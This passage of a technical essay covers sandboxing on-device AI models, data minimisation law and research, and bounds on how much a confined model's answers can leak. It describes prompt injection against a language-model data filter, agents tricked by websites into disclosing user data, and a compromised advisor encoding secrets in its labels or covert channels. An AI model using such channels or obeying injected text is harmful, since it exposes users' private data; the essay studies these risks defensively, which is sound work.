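An app with the required permission sends its request to the system server, which checks the permission and forwards the request to the isolated process. Android's developers added further checks during development. One change, preserved in OmniROM's *Add bundle validations on request/response and state params*, makes data sent to the isolated process essentially read-only. Another, which Bandaru describes in *Addressing previous todo comments and feedback*, identifies the requesting app to the inference service so that the service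 can validate requests or limit how many each app makes.

Unlike Firefox and Chromium, Android lets the inference service request more data from the calling app while processing an inference request. This can help with data minimisation, since the app can send a little at first and add more only if the model needs it. But a compromised inference service could use the same mechanism to request data unrelated to the task, so the app has to check each time whether the model needs the requested data.

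The isolated process can't open a network connection, but it can still leak data through the answers it returns to apps, which may have network access. If an attacker compromised the process while it handled one app's request, and it then served a second app, it could hide the first app's data in an answer to the second. AOSP Books therefore goes too far in claiming that the design prevents even a compromised inference engine from leaking model weights or user data.

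#### AICore and Private Compute Core

AICore is Android's system service for running Gemini Nano on behalf of apps. Google's *Gemini Nano* states that AICore isolates requests from one another and keeps no record of inputs or outputs after processing them. An Android change that added the programming interface for the isolated inference service refers to an internal design named "isolated-aicore" (Bandaru, *Adding SystemAPIs to access ondevice intelligence remote implementation*). This suggests that Google designed the interface with AICore in mind, though Google's description of AICore doesn't specify how it isolates requests.

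AICore has no direct internet access. It downloads models through Private Compute Services, a separate open-source app. Android also restricts which other packages AICore can connect to, and only a full operating-system update can change these restrictions.

These restrictions come from Private Compute Core, which Google introduced in Android 12 for features that process sensitive data. One such feature captions speech, another recognises music playing nearby, and a third suggests replies to messages. Their code can be closed source, so users can't easily inspect what it does with their data. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022) explains that routing all network traffic through open-source code lets outsiders verify what can leave the device. At that time, Private Compute Services offered three kinds of connection:

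- **Model downloads.** A feature can download models from a fixed list, but it can't upload anything this way.
- **Private lookups.** A feature can retrieve an item from a server's database, while encryption prevents the server from learning which item it was.
- **Combined results.** A device can train a model or calculate statistics on local data and send the result. A cryptographic protocol combines it with results from many other devices, often thousands, before Google can read it.

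The last of these sends out information derived from the user's data, so information can leave the phone even with "no direct internet access". How well that information is protected depends on the cryptographic protocol and on how many devices take part.

Private Compute Core limits where data can go much more strictly than what its features can read. In 2022, the Google package that contained many of these features requested access to the camera, text messages, contacts, call history and location. *Private Compute Core Architecture* considers such permissions generally safe because of the limits on sharing. HWInference, by contrast, receives only the audio or text for a task. A feature that reacts to whatever is on the screen may need the broader access, but a single flaw in the limits on sharing would then expose far more data.

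Android's suggested replies show how hard it is to restrict every outgoing route. Android displays the suggestions inside the user's keyboard app in a way that prevents the keyboard from reading them. The keyboard could still find out how many were on screen. If typing a letter removed some of them, a malicious keyboard could guess their contents from the changing number. Android therefore stops filtering the suggestions after a few keystrokes.

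### Memory, hardware access and delay

Running a large model in its own process adds little overhead compared with the resources its weights need. Android Authority reported in August 2026 that Chrome's local models take up about 4 GB of disk space and need about 20 GB free to install. Chrome tests the computer's GPU and chooses a version of Gemini Nano with about 4 billion or 2 billion parameters. Some computers without a suitable GPU can run the model on the main processor instead.

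Passing the model to the process as an open file can reduce memory use. The process can map the file, and the operating system reads each part from disk only when the process uses it. Mozilla reports significant savings for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Processes that map the same file can also share the copy in main memory. But they can't normally share copies in GPU memory this way, and each session still needs memory for its own context.

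#### Access to the GPU

Letting a process use the GPU exposes the graphics driver to that process. The driver runs partly in the kernel, so a flaw in it may let the process escape the sandbox. Processes that share a GPU may also leak data to each other through side channels.

The start-up code from Chromium (2023) shows that the sandbox has to accommodate the model's libraries and hardware drivers. The service loads the inference library before applying the sandbox. On Windows and Linux, it also briefly creates a device on each suitable GPU, which loads the drivers while they can still access the files they need. On Linux, a small broker then opens permitted files for the service, with different rules for AMD, Intel and NVIDIA hardware. A later change, Chromium's *ondevice*, added files needed by XNNPACK, a library for running models on the main processor.

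Drivers can also rule out a stronger sandbox. On Windows, Chromium uses a separate process to prepare models for WebNN, an interface that lets websites run their own models. Chromium runs its model service in AppContainer, but it can't do the same for the WebNN process because the hardware drivers don't work with the strict version of AppContainer it uses.

A model that runs on the main processor does not need GPU access. Google (2025) supports this for Gemini Nano, though it is typically slower. Small models lose little speed this way. Island describes a 31 KB model that Chrome runs on the main processor to predict whether someone will allow notifications from a website, using a few statistics about their earlier choices. A phishing advisor that receives three numbers could be equally small. It could run in Chromium's tightest sandbox, or in the browser process if its developers follow the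 Rule of 2.

#### Start-up delay

Large models take time to load. Die4Ever2005 reported a load time of 2.9 seconds. A phishing warning that arrives three seconds late might appear after the user has started typing a password. The browser could start the advisor's process early, but the process would then use memory even if the user never opened a suspicious page.

Browsers usually compromise by keeping a process or model ready for a while after use. By default, Chromium keeps an idle model for five minutes. Firefox's text generator also waits before shutting down its process, in case another request follows. Waiting longer avoids more startup delays but keeps memory in use and may leave data from earlier requests in the process for longer.

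#### Sharing one model

Models can take up a lot of storage and memory, which encourages developers to share one model among as many apps and user accounts as possible. With AICore, apps don't each have to download and store their own model. Android's system service for on-device inference runs once for the whole device, rather than once per user account, to save memory.

Two processes can share a model's weights by mapping the same read-only file, while each keeps its own prompts and context private. This works best on a CPU, where both processes can use the same copy of the weights. On a GPU, the second process will usually need another copy, which may not fit in the GPU's memory.

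A phishing advisor that reads whole pages would therefore be a poor candidate for a shared language model. Using Chrome's existing model service would save gigabytes, but would put the user's bank balance in the same process as prompts written by websites. A small dedicated classifier would take fewer resources to isolate, and it only has to choose among four labels.

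## Limiting the data an advisor receives

A sandbox limits what an advisor can access on its own, but the host can still give it far more data than the task requires. Data minimisation means supplying and keeping only the data needed for a stated purpose. It is a legal principle that researchers have also formulated as a testable optimisation problem.

### The legal principle

The best-known data minimisation rule is Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing, as quoted in *Data Protection Principles* from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The UK's version has the same wording, and the British regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to identify the minimum amount of personal data they need and hold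 no more.

Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, read data minimisation as three requirements. Data is adequate if there is enough of it for the purpose, so the principle can sometimes require more data, such as when sparse records would give inaccurate results for a minority group. Data is relevant if it has a real connection to the purpose. A shop that asks for a date of birth to recommend products would probably fail here. If less data would give similarly robust results, the rest is probably not necessary. All three requirements depend on the purpose. "Improving user experience" is generally too vague to count as one, and it is much easier to test data against a specific purpose such as "detecting phishing pages".

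The wording of Article 5(1)(c) did not change in 2025 or 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. A review by the law firm Kennedys, *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, lists an amendment to Article 5(1)(b), the rule on purposes, but none to 5(1)(c). The package would also add an article on machine learning that requires safeguards, including minimisation. It is not yet law. The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next day, White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that the European Parliament still had to agree on its own position. In mid-November *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page of the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the changes as planned.

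The Court of Justice of the EU has made the test of necessity stricter. The case concerned the French rail company SNCF Connect, which required customers who bought tickets online to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". The court's summary, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), says that collecting titles is not objectively indispensable, particularly if the aim is to personalise commercial messages. According to Taylor Wessing's *ECJ tightens standards for the criteria of necessity* (2025), an organisation must now consider whether it could achieve its purpose in a comparable way by other means. The phishing advisor's developers therefore could not justify using page text just by showing that it improves the labels. They would also have to consider whether a few numbers would work about as well. This question is worth asking even for data that never leaves the user's device, whether or not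 the law applies there.

Minimisation is easy to confuse with access control, encryption and anonymisation. Access control restricts who may read the data that a system holds, whereas minimisation determines whether the advisor receives the data at all. Encryption hides data from anyone without the key, but an advisor normally needs the readable form to compute its answer, so encryption doesn't protect the data from the advisor. Anonymisation breaks the link between data and a person without necessarily reducing the amount of data. For example, the browser could strip the user's name from a page and still send everything else. Biega and colleagues recommend anonymising data where possible, but they consider anonymisation too hard to achieve in practice to replace minimisation in many settings.

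### What "smallest" means

A working definition of data minimisation for advisors is giving the advisor the smallest input that keeps the quality of its advice above a chosen level. Someone has to choose that level and decide how to measure quality, and both choices affect how much data the advisor gets.

Biega and colleagues propose two versions of data minimisation for recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. Let *k* be the number of data points the system sees about each user, and λ the largest acceptable loss of quality compared with using all the data. Global minimisation finds the smallest *k* that keeps the average loss across all users at or below λ. Per-user minimisation finds the smallest *k* that keeps every individual user's loss at or below λ.

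A global limit on accuracy loss can allow much larger losses for some users than a per-user limit would. Suppose a phishing advisor labels 95% of pages correctly when it reads the full text, and 95% of its users read English while 5% read Maltese. With a reduced input, accuracy stays at 95% for English pages but falls to 60% for Maltese ones. Average accuracy falls only to 93.25%, which is within a global limit of two percentage points, but Maltese readers lose 35 points, far more than the same limit would allow if it applied to each user.

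Both versions give every user the same *k*. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025) objects that people differ in how much data a recommender needs from them, so a fixed size may not be the best reading of the law. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, avoid a fixed size by deciding separately for every cell of a table. Each row holds one person's record and each column one feature. Their problem is:

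minimise ‖B‖₁ subject to J(θ_B) − J(θ) ≤ α

B marks which cells to keep, and ‖B‖₁ counts them. θ is the model trained on the whole table, and θ_B is the model trained on the remaining cells. J measures a model's average error on the original data, and α is the largest increase in error that the designer will accept. Finding the exact minimum number of cells within that limit is impractical because every candidate B requires training another model, so the researchers used approximate methods. They studied training data. The host of an advisor mostly has to decide what to send with each request, but the trade-off between the amount of data and the error is the same.

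Counting cells treats an account number and a count of password fields as equally large. That is one of several ways in which "smallest" is ambiguous, because the browser can shrink the phishing advisor's input along at least four dimensions:

- It can send fewer fields, for example by leaving out the length of the address.
- It can send fewer records, by consulting the advisor only about pages with a password field.
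- It can send coarser values, such as "short", "medium" or "long" instead of an exact length.
- It can shorten retention, by erasing each input once the advisor has answered.

These dimensions don't combine into a single measure. Three numbers about every page a user visits in a year could reveal a pattern of browsing, while the full text of one page could reveal a bank balance, and neither dataset is smaller in every respect. Even by a single measure, many different datasets may be minimal. Ganesh and colleagues ran one of their algorithms five times on the same bank data, each time removing 75% of the cells, and no two of the resulting datasets overlapped by more than 25.51%. A developer who finds one minimal input may therefore have missed another of the same size that is less sensitive.

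### Four techniques applied to the phishing advisor

#### Computing features in the host

The browser can reduce a page to three numbers (the number of password fields, the length of the address, and a flag for whether the form submits to another site) before passing anything to the advisor. The renderer that displays the page is a sensible place to compute them because it already holds the page and runs in a sandbox.

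If two pages produce the same numbers, the advisor has to give them the same label. Suppose a bank's real login page has one password field, a 38-character address and a form that stays on the bank's site, which gives 1, 38 and 0. An attacker can produce the same numbers by copying the page to their own domain, padding the address to 38 characters and collecting the passwords on the server that hosts the copy. Training cannot help the advisor distinguish these pages, although a person might be able to if they saw the bank's logo next to a strange address.

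The developers could add a fourth feature for whether the page looks like a known bank's site but has an address that the bank doesn't use. This would move much of the difficult work from the advisor to the host, which would have to compare images from a hostile page with a list of logos. The code that does this would need its own sandbox.

#### Replacing content with abstract identifiers

The browser can send the advisor "brand 17" instead of a bank's name and keep the table that matches numbers to brands to itself. It can also replace people's names and sums of money with placeholders. Websites that use Firefox's speech recognition similarly supply a language tag such as "fr", never the name of a model file.

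When the browser replaces an address with a number, the advisor loses any clues in the original wording. For example, a digit 1 in place of a letter l is a strong sign of a fake address, but the advisor can't detect it from the number. The advisor also gets no useful information about a brand that is missing from the table. If a site always gets the same number, a compromised advisor can link the user's visits to it. Choosing new numbers for every request prevents this, but then the advisor can't recognise a site it assessed a minute earlier.

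Placeholders don't necessarily take data outside the GDPR. The European Commission proposed clarifying that information is not personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities strongly urged lawmakers to reject this change, which they said would narrow the law, and the member states kept the existing definition in their negotiating position. A browser maker that sends placeholders to another company's advisor should therefore not assume that the GDPR no longer applies.

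#### Filtering by purpose

The host can also list the data each purpose needs and send only that. For phishing detection, it might send the password form, its labels and the nearest paragraph of text, but not a table of transactions or an inbox. The advisor then misses clues elsewhere on the page, such as a banner threatening to close the account within 24 hours. An attacker who knows the rule can put the persuasive text outside the part of the page that the host sends.

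Filtering whole pages has a similar weakness. If the browser sends the advisor data only about pages with a password field, the advisor receives nothing about most of what the user reads. This greatly improves privacy, but it also means the advisor can't flag a fake shop that asks only for a card number.

#### Deleting after use

If the advisor deletes each page after labelling it, an attacker who later takes over the process can read the current page but not earlier ones. A compromised advisor can ignore an instruction to delete, so ending the process gives the host a stronger guarantee. However, the advisor then starts more slowly next time and can't do anything that depends on history, such as detect that three unrelated addresses led to the same form. Developers also lose the records they would use to investigate a false alarm.

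### How much data can a host remove?

Biega and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on the data supplied to a system when it makes a prediction. They used film ratings from about 2,500 MovieLens users who had each rated at least 45 films. The system had all the ratings from 70% of the users. For each of the others, they set aside 30% of the ratings as a test and gave the system only some of the rest. They compared nearest neighbours, which looks for users with similar tastes, with matrix factorisation, which represents tastes as a short list of numbers.

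The table shows the results when the researchers chose the ratings at random. The error is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and actual ratings, which are on a scale from 0.5 to 5.

| Ratings seen per user | Share withheld | Error, nearest neighbours | Error, matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.051 | 0.861 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
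| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| All available | 0% | 0.915 | 0.818 |

With matrix factorisation, withholding 90% of a user's ratings increased the error by only 0.025. Which ratings the system received also mattered. When it received ratings only for a user's favourite films, 15 ratings produced a larger error (0.999) than one rating (0.886), probably because they gave a lopsided picture of the user's taste.

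These averages make minimisation look somewhat better than it is. Ratings cluster tightly, with three of the ten possible values making up 61% of those in the system's data, so even a crude prediction is rarely far off. On a measure of how well the system ranked its top ten films, matrix factorisation scored 0.793 whether it had one of the user's ratings or all of them. The user's own data contributed almost nothing to that ranking, which is a good reason not to collect it but weak evidence about tasks where the data matters more.

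Some users also lost much more accuracy than average. Biega and colleagues tried to explain these differences using six user characteristics, including the number of ratings and the similarity to other users. The characteristics explained at most about 10% of the variation for nearest neighbours and at most about 40% for matrix factorisation. A host would therefore struggle to identify in advance which users need to supply more data. The researchers worry that these users may include minorities, because a system with data from few similar people has less information to draw on.

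Ganesh and colleagues found similar redundancy in training data. On a dataset of 11,162 customers contacted in a bank's telemarketing campaign, their best algorithm kept 18.75% of the data and lost 2% in accuracy, or kept 6.25% and lost 5%. They also removed much of the data from a set of 1,797 images of handwritten digits, where many pixels near the edges are always blank.

Limiting the data is harder with language models because a prompt has no fixed columns. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a method that removes each sensitive detail in a prompt, replaces it with a more general description, or keeps it. The method searches the possible versions from least to most revealing and stops at the first that still gets a good enough answer from the model that will receive the prompt.

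On real prompts with open-ended requests, GPT-5, then a leading model, needed little of the sensitive detail. The search removed 85.7% of the sensitive items, generalised 8.6% and kept 5.7%. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, it had to keep 69.7%. Newer models have overtaken both, but the gap suggests that a small advisor running on the user's device may need far more personal detail than a large one on a company's server. Minimising what the model reads can therefore lead to a different design from minimising what leaves the device.

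The search also has to try candidate prompts on the receiving model, so it measures how much a host could remove but is impractical as a filter before each request. A deployed filter has to guess which details matter. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* reports gaps in one common shortcut, having a language model judge the balance between privacy and usefulness.

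### Minimisation for agents

An agent's data needs can change during a task, so its host can't always prepare a fixed set of fields. *AirGapAgent* (2024) handles this by separating the choice of data from the conversation in which the agent uses it. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table at a restaurant. The design treats this request as trusted because it comes from the user, and the request usually indicates what the restaurant will need, such as a name, a time and a phone number. One language model selects those items from the user's data before a second model talks to the restaurant. If the restaurant's system then falsely claims an emergency and asks for medical records, the second model can't disclose them because it never received them.

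This design is used because a single model with all the user's data relies on the context to decide what is appropriate to share, and the other party can change the context. *AirGapAgent* describes models as inherently unable to prevent this. The design makes the agent less flexible. A restaurant may have a legitimate question about allergies that the original request didn't suggest, and the agent then has to go back to the user or leave it unanswered.

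*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) simulates complete web tasks in which agents hold more data than they need, and checks whether they use sensitive information only where the task requires it. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models were all prone to using unnecessary information, even with no attacker involved. Prompting them to be careful reduced the problem. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The method remains more useful, because running the whole task gave a more realistic measure than asking a model questions about privacy.

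Newer evidence also counts against relying on instructions. *GapLeak* (2026) distinguishes what an agent is authorised to use from what it can reach. Agents that lacked information needed for a task tended to look for it in sources they were not supposed to use, and misleading guidance on a website could then get them to disclose what they had gathered. Least-privilege instructions only partly reduced the leaks, and the agents completed fewer tasks. *GapLeak* makes the same criticism of AirGapAgent's filtering, because more sensitive sources may remain within the agent's reach, as when an agent receives only a name and a phone number but can still open the user's inbox.

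A sandboxed phishing advisor avoids this problem because it can access only the data the browser sends. It loses this protection if it can request more data, as Android's inference service can, and the browser grants every request.

### Inferring what the host removed

The main objection to minimisation is that removed data can often be inferred from what remains, because features of real people and pages are correlated. Ganesh and colleagues tested this with two attacks on their reduced datasets.

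In the reconstruction attack, the attacker fills in missing cells using averages and correlations from public data of the same kind. The attack could restore a significant part of the digit images after half of the cells were removed. Some risk remained for both the bank data and the images, even at the highest levels of minimisation.

In the re-identification attack, the attacker has a person's full record and ranks the reduced records by how closely they match it. The score is the average of one divided by the correct record's rank, so it is 1 if the correct record always comes first. With most of the algorithms, the score for the digits stayed close to 1 even when only about 20% of the data remained. Removing whole columns, which most resembles sending fewer fields to an advisor, did not effectively reduce this risk in either dataset.

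Biega and colleagues also found, using film ratings, that deleting nearly all the data made users only slightly harder to identify. When profiles held up to 100 ratings, an attacker needed to know an average of 1.55 of them to single out a user. When profiles held only three randomly chosen ratings, the average rose to 2.02.

Ganesh and colleagues' re-identification test assumes that the attacker already has a person's full record, and such an attacker may have little left to learn. For a phishing advisor, though, the assumption is realistic because web pages are mostly public. An attacker could compute the three numbers for every popular login page in advance and look up whatever the advisor receives. If there are 5 possible counts of password fields, 100 possible lengths and 2 values for the form, there are 1,000 combinations, and a list of 10,000 pages would average ten pages for each.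 With three ranges for the count and four for the length, there are only 24 combinations, with more than 400 pages each on average. Some combinations would be much rarer than others and might still match only one page.

The three numbers don't depend on the bank balance, so an advisor can't recover it from them, though knowing which bank someone uses might support a rough guess about their wealth. The objection is strongest where the remaining data is closely related to what the host removed. A developer can check for this by trying to infer the removed data from what remains.

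Privacy can be included in the optimisation instead of being assumed to follow from a smaller dataset. Ganesh and colleagues scored features to favour removing the riskier ones. These were features with many distinct values, such as phone numbers, when the threat was re-identification, and features that correlate strongly with others when it was reconstruction. A moderate weight on these scores cut the re-identification risk for the digits by more than half at the same accuracy. The improvement against reconstruction was smaller, and a heavier weight gave a worse trade-off. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), on detecting unusual events in video, similarly measures privacy leakage alongside performance when comparing ways to minimise data.

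Biega and colleagues instead reply that minimisation was never meant to define privacy and belongs to a broader idea of the fair and proper use of information. On this view, the browser shouldn't send a bank balance to a phishing advisor, even if someone could guess it anyway, because the advisor doesn't need it. This is reasonable as a legal position, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know how much a compromised advisor would learn. *SoK: Data Minimization in Machine Learning* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) offers a more useful framework for that, which specifies where in the data's path minimisation happens and which adversary it should stop. For example, computing features in the renderer protects the page from a hijacked advisor, but not from a hijacked renderer.

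The evidence shows that halving the data does not necessarily halve the risk. Minimisation is still useful because an attacker can infer only what the remaining data implies, whereas one who receives the whole page can read everything on it directly. Some disclosure is unavoidable because, if good advice depends on an attribute, any adequate input must reveal something about it.

### The minimiser is a sensitive component

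The component that reduces the data, the minimiser, must first read all of it. If the browser adds a new process that turns whole pages into three numbers, an attacker who takes over that process can read the bank balance that the advisor no longer receives. Moving the risk is worthwhile only if the minimiser is safer than the advisor or would have held the data anyway. The renderer meets the second condition because it already holds the data for its own page. A separate service that reads pages from every site would gain access to data it did not otherwise need, and could easily become the most valuable target in the design.

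Using a language model as the minimiser adds a risk of prompt injection. *AirGapAgent* avoids this by having the minimiser choose data based on the user's request, before the other party can influence the choice. The phishing advisor's browser can't fully copy this approach, because hostile and private text can arrive on the same page. A webmail page may show an attacker's message next to the user's private ones, and that message could contain an instruction to treat the whole inbox as relevant.

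Simple code is therefore usually the better choice for the minimiser. A function that counts password fields doesn't follow instructions in the text, and developers can test it thoroughly. The Rule of 2 still applies to it because it parses a hostile page. The browser should also check that the function's output is exactly three numbers within fixed ranges. With that check, a hijacked minimiser could still send false numbers or hide a little private data in them, but it couldn't pass the page itself to the advisor.

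## Confinement and the number of bits an answer can leak

An advisor that has read private data can reveal some of it even from inside a tight sandbox, because it has to return an answer. The number of possible answers sets an upper limit on how much one answer can reveal. The limit is 2 bits for the phishing advisor's four labels, but thousands of bits for a few paragraphs of text. This limit holds even if an attacker controls the advisor. But it applies only to what a particular observer sees, so a designer has to specify whether that observer is the browser, another user of the computer or someone outside it.

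### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Suppose a company runs such a program to calculate its payroll. The company can restrict the program to the salary file, but the program may still calculate wrongly or leak the salaries to its owner. Wrong results give the company evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Confining the program means preventing it from sending information to anyone except its caller. Lampson accepts that this may stop some programs from working.

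The observer in Lampson's note is the service's owner. By this definition, the phishing advisor leaks nothing by returning a label to the browser, because the browser is the caller and already has the page. A leak occurs if the browser's reaction lets somebody else work out the label, or if the advisor sends information out by another route. The table lists Lampson's examples of such routes and their equivalents for the phishing advisor.

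| Route | How the service uses it | Equivalent for the phishing advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | It keeps the data until its owner calls it | One process reads pages from many sites |
| Permanent file | It writes the data to its owner's directory | The sandbox denies access to files |
| Temporary file | It lets its owner read a working file before deleting it | The sandbox denies access to files |
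| Message | It sends the data to one of its owner's processes | The only message channel leads to the browser |
| Bill | It encodes the data in the amount it charges | The browser sends usage statistics or crash reports to the model's maker |
| File locks | It opens and closes files, and its owner checks which are in use | The advisor can't open files itself |
| System load | It varies how much it computes, and its owner measures the computer's speed | The sandbox doesn't prevent this |

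The file-lock route works even if the service has permission only to read. On some systems, a program can't open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The service can therefore set a shared bit by opening or closing a file, and the service's owner can test the bit by trying to open the same file for writing. Lampson's scheme uses three such files. The service sets one to the bit it wants to send, then uses another to signal that the bit is ready. The owner reads the bit and uses the third file to confirm. Both sides then reset their signals, and they can repeat the process to send a stream of any length.

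The system-load route is noisier because other programs also affect the computer's speed. Lampson points out that a suitable code can still get the data through reliably if the service has any effect at all on performance, though the data rate may be very low.

Lampson sorts these routes into three categories. Storage channels use something that the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a file or a lock. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, have a proper purpose that the service abuses. Covert channels, such as system load, are "not intended for information transfer at all". Later writers often use "covert channel" more broadly, to include file locks.

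### Rules for confining a program

Lampson's first requirement is that a confined program keep no memory between calls. Otherwise it could collect a customer's data and return it when the program's owner calls. The simplest additional rule is total isolation, under which the program may not call any other program. Lampson considers this impractical because it also rules out calls to the supervisor, roughly today's kernel. Reading a file or waiting for a turn on the processor involves the supervisor, and the examples of file locks and system load show that even these ordinary operations can leak information.

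Lampson therefore replaces total isolation with transitivity, the rule that if a confined program calls another program, the customer must either trust that program or confine it too. Browser sandboxes follow this pattern. The phishing advisor can call only the kernel and the browser, and the user has to trust both. If the advisor uses the graphics processor, the user has to trust the graphics driver too.

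A trusted supervisor must block every route that a confined program could use to leak information. Lampson thinks storage channels are fairly straightforward to block once someone has found them all. For example, if an outsider wants to write to a file that the confined program is reading, the supervisor can give the program a private copy. The outsider then can't tell that anyone was reading the file.

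Legitimate and covert channels must be masked, meaning that the caller decides what goes into them. The customer therefore sets the bill. Lampson admits that this sounds absurd, but compares it to a purchase order, where the buyer states a price and the seller can refuse the job. A browser that reports the phishing advisor's running time to the model's maker could mask that channel by reporting 50 milliseconds for every page.

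The supervisor also has to enforce the mask, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. This can use a lot of resources. Lampson mentions that customers who can tolerate some leakage could use fewer resources by limiting the capacity of the channels instead of closing them.

He acknowledges that the rules work only if the supervisor's designers have found every channel, and he doubts that anyone can do this rigorously for a system of even moderate complexity. His list contains the possibilities he could think of. It omits processor caches, for example, which later became one of the most important ways for data to escape.

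### Why useful advice reveals something

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, a strict standard for keeping information from an observer. Suppose Alice and Bob use the same system. Alice does not interfere with Bob if he would see the same outputs whatever she did. In a system that responds to commands, one can delete all of Alice's commands from any command history and check that Bob's outputs stay the same.

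For a single request, let *s* be the secret, *p* the public part of the input, and *f*(*s*, *p*) what the observer sees. Noninterference requires:

*f*(*s*₁, *p*) = *f*(*s*₂, *p*) for every *p* and every two secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂

If the whole page is secret and the observer sees the label, the phishing advisor can satisfy noninterference only by giving every page the same label, which would make it useless. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, notes that noninterference can be too strong a condition for such reasons. Even a login check violates it, because when OpenSSH's monitor rejects a password, an attacker learns that the password is wrong. Smith (2011), in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, describes small leaks as unavoidable in practical systems.

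An advisor can still satisfy noninterference for part of its input. With the three-number input, for example, the label can't depend on the user's bank balance, even if an attacker controls the advisor. This is a stronger guarantee than any limit on the advisor's output. Noninterference also depends on the observer. If the browser only stores the labels in a local log, it behaves the same way towards a website whatever the label is, apart from possible effects on timing and load.

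### Measuring leakage in bits

When some leakage is unavoidable, the designer needs to measure it. Early work used mutual information, Claude Shannon's measure of how much one quantity reveals about another on average. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, argued that an average can hide a serious leak. In his example, which Mestel repeats, a system reveals the whole secret one time in eight and otherwise nothing. If the secret is a random 128-bit key, an attacker who watches the system once has a one-in-eight chance of learning the entire key, even though the mutual information is only 16 bits, which seems to leave 112 bits unknown.

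Smith's alternative, min-entropy leakage, measures how much an output improves an observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Let π(*x*) be the probability of secret *x* before the observer sees anything, and *C*(*x*, *y*) the probability of output *y* if the secret is *x*. In the notation of Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, the chances of a correct guess before and after seeing the output are:

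V(π) = max over *x* of π(*x*)

V(π, *C*) = sum over *y* of [max over *x* of π(*x*) · *C*(*x*, *y*)]

Before seeing an output, the observer should guess the most likely secret. Afterwards, the observer should choose the best guess for the output that appeared, and the sum adds up the chances of success. The leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two:

leakage = log₂ [V(π, *C*) / V(π)]

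One bit of leakage therefore doubles the chance of a correct guess. In Smith's example, the chance rises from 2⁻¹²⁸ to about 2⁻³, so the leakage is about 125 bits.

#### The limit for one answer

An upper limit follows quickly from these definitions. Since *C*(*x*, *y*) is a probability, it is at most 1, so each term in the sum is at most V(π). If there are *n* possible outputs, the sum is at most *n* · V(π), which gives:

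leakage ≤ log₂ *n*

In other words, *n* outputs let the observer prepare *n* guesses, one for each output, and none is more likely to be right than the best guess was at the start. Mestel shows that a system without randomness reaches this limit exactly if all *n* outputs can occur and every secret is equally likely.

The phishing advisor has four labels, so one label leaks at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Suppose a page contains a random 128-bit login key. An observer with one guess has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of getting it right. Seeing the label raises that chance to at most 4 × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻¹²⁶. A compromised advisor could reach this limit by using the label to send the key's first two bits, for example *safe* for 00 and *suspicious* for 01.

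The derivation assumes nothing about how the advisor chooses its label, so the limit is especially useful for learned components. It holds even if nobody understands the model, and whether the model is honest, badly trained or under an attacker's control. Calculating the actual leakage is much harder because it requires the probability of each label for every possible page. Kawamoto and colleagues regard this calculation as infeasible for large systems and study ways to estimate the leakage from smaller parts.

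Under a result Mestel cites, nicknamed the "miracle" theorem, an attacker who would benefit from a partly correct guess can't increase the expected benefit by more than the same factor. The factor also applies to secrets that are related to the page but not on it, such as the user's income.

#### What two bits can reveal

Two bits are negligible for a long random key but can be everything for a small secret:

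| Secret | Chance of a correct guess before | Highest possible chance after one label |
|---|---|---|
| 128-bit random key | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁶ |
| Random four-digit PIN | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Which of four banks the user has, all equally likely | 1 in 4 | Certain |
| Whether the user has an overdraft, if both answers are equally likely | 1 in 2 | Certain |

Most private facts about people resemble the last two rows more than the first. A designer can't rely on a small set of labels to protect them, and has to keep the facts out of the advisor's input.

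Min-entropy leakage also averages over the possible outputs, so it can hide harm to one person. Suppose a page belongs to one of 1,000 equally likely customers, and a compromised advisor returns *suspicious* only for customer 17 and *safe* for everyone else. An observer's chance of identifying the customer rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a leakage of 1 bit. But if the label is *suspicious*, the observer knows the page belongs to customer 17.

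The host can reduce the leakage below 2 bits by adding randomness. Suppose that half the time, the browser replaces the label with one chosen at random from the four. No page can then produce a given label with probability above 5/8. Summing this maximum over the four labels gives 2.5, so the leakage is at most log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3 bits. However, the browser would act on the wrong label three times in eight, which is far too often for a security warning.

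In *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011) found a similar conflict in differential privacy, a better-known form of randomisation that limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any answer. They proved that this also limits min-entropy leakage. At the strictest setting, the answer reveals nothing and is practically useless.

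#### Counting what each observer sees

The number *n* in the limit is the number of different things that the observer might see, which may be larger or smaller than the number of labels. For the phishing advisor, it depends on what the browser does with each label:

| Observer | What the observer sees | Limit for one page |
|---|---|---|
| The browser | One of four labels | 2 bits, but it already has the page |
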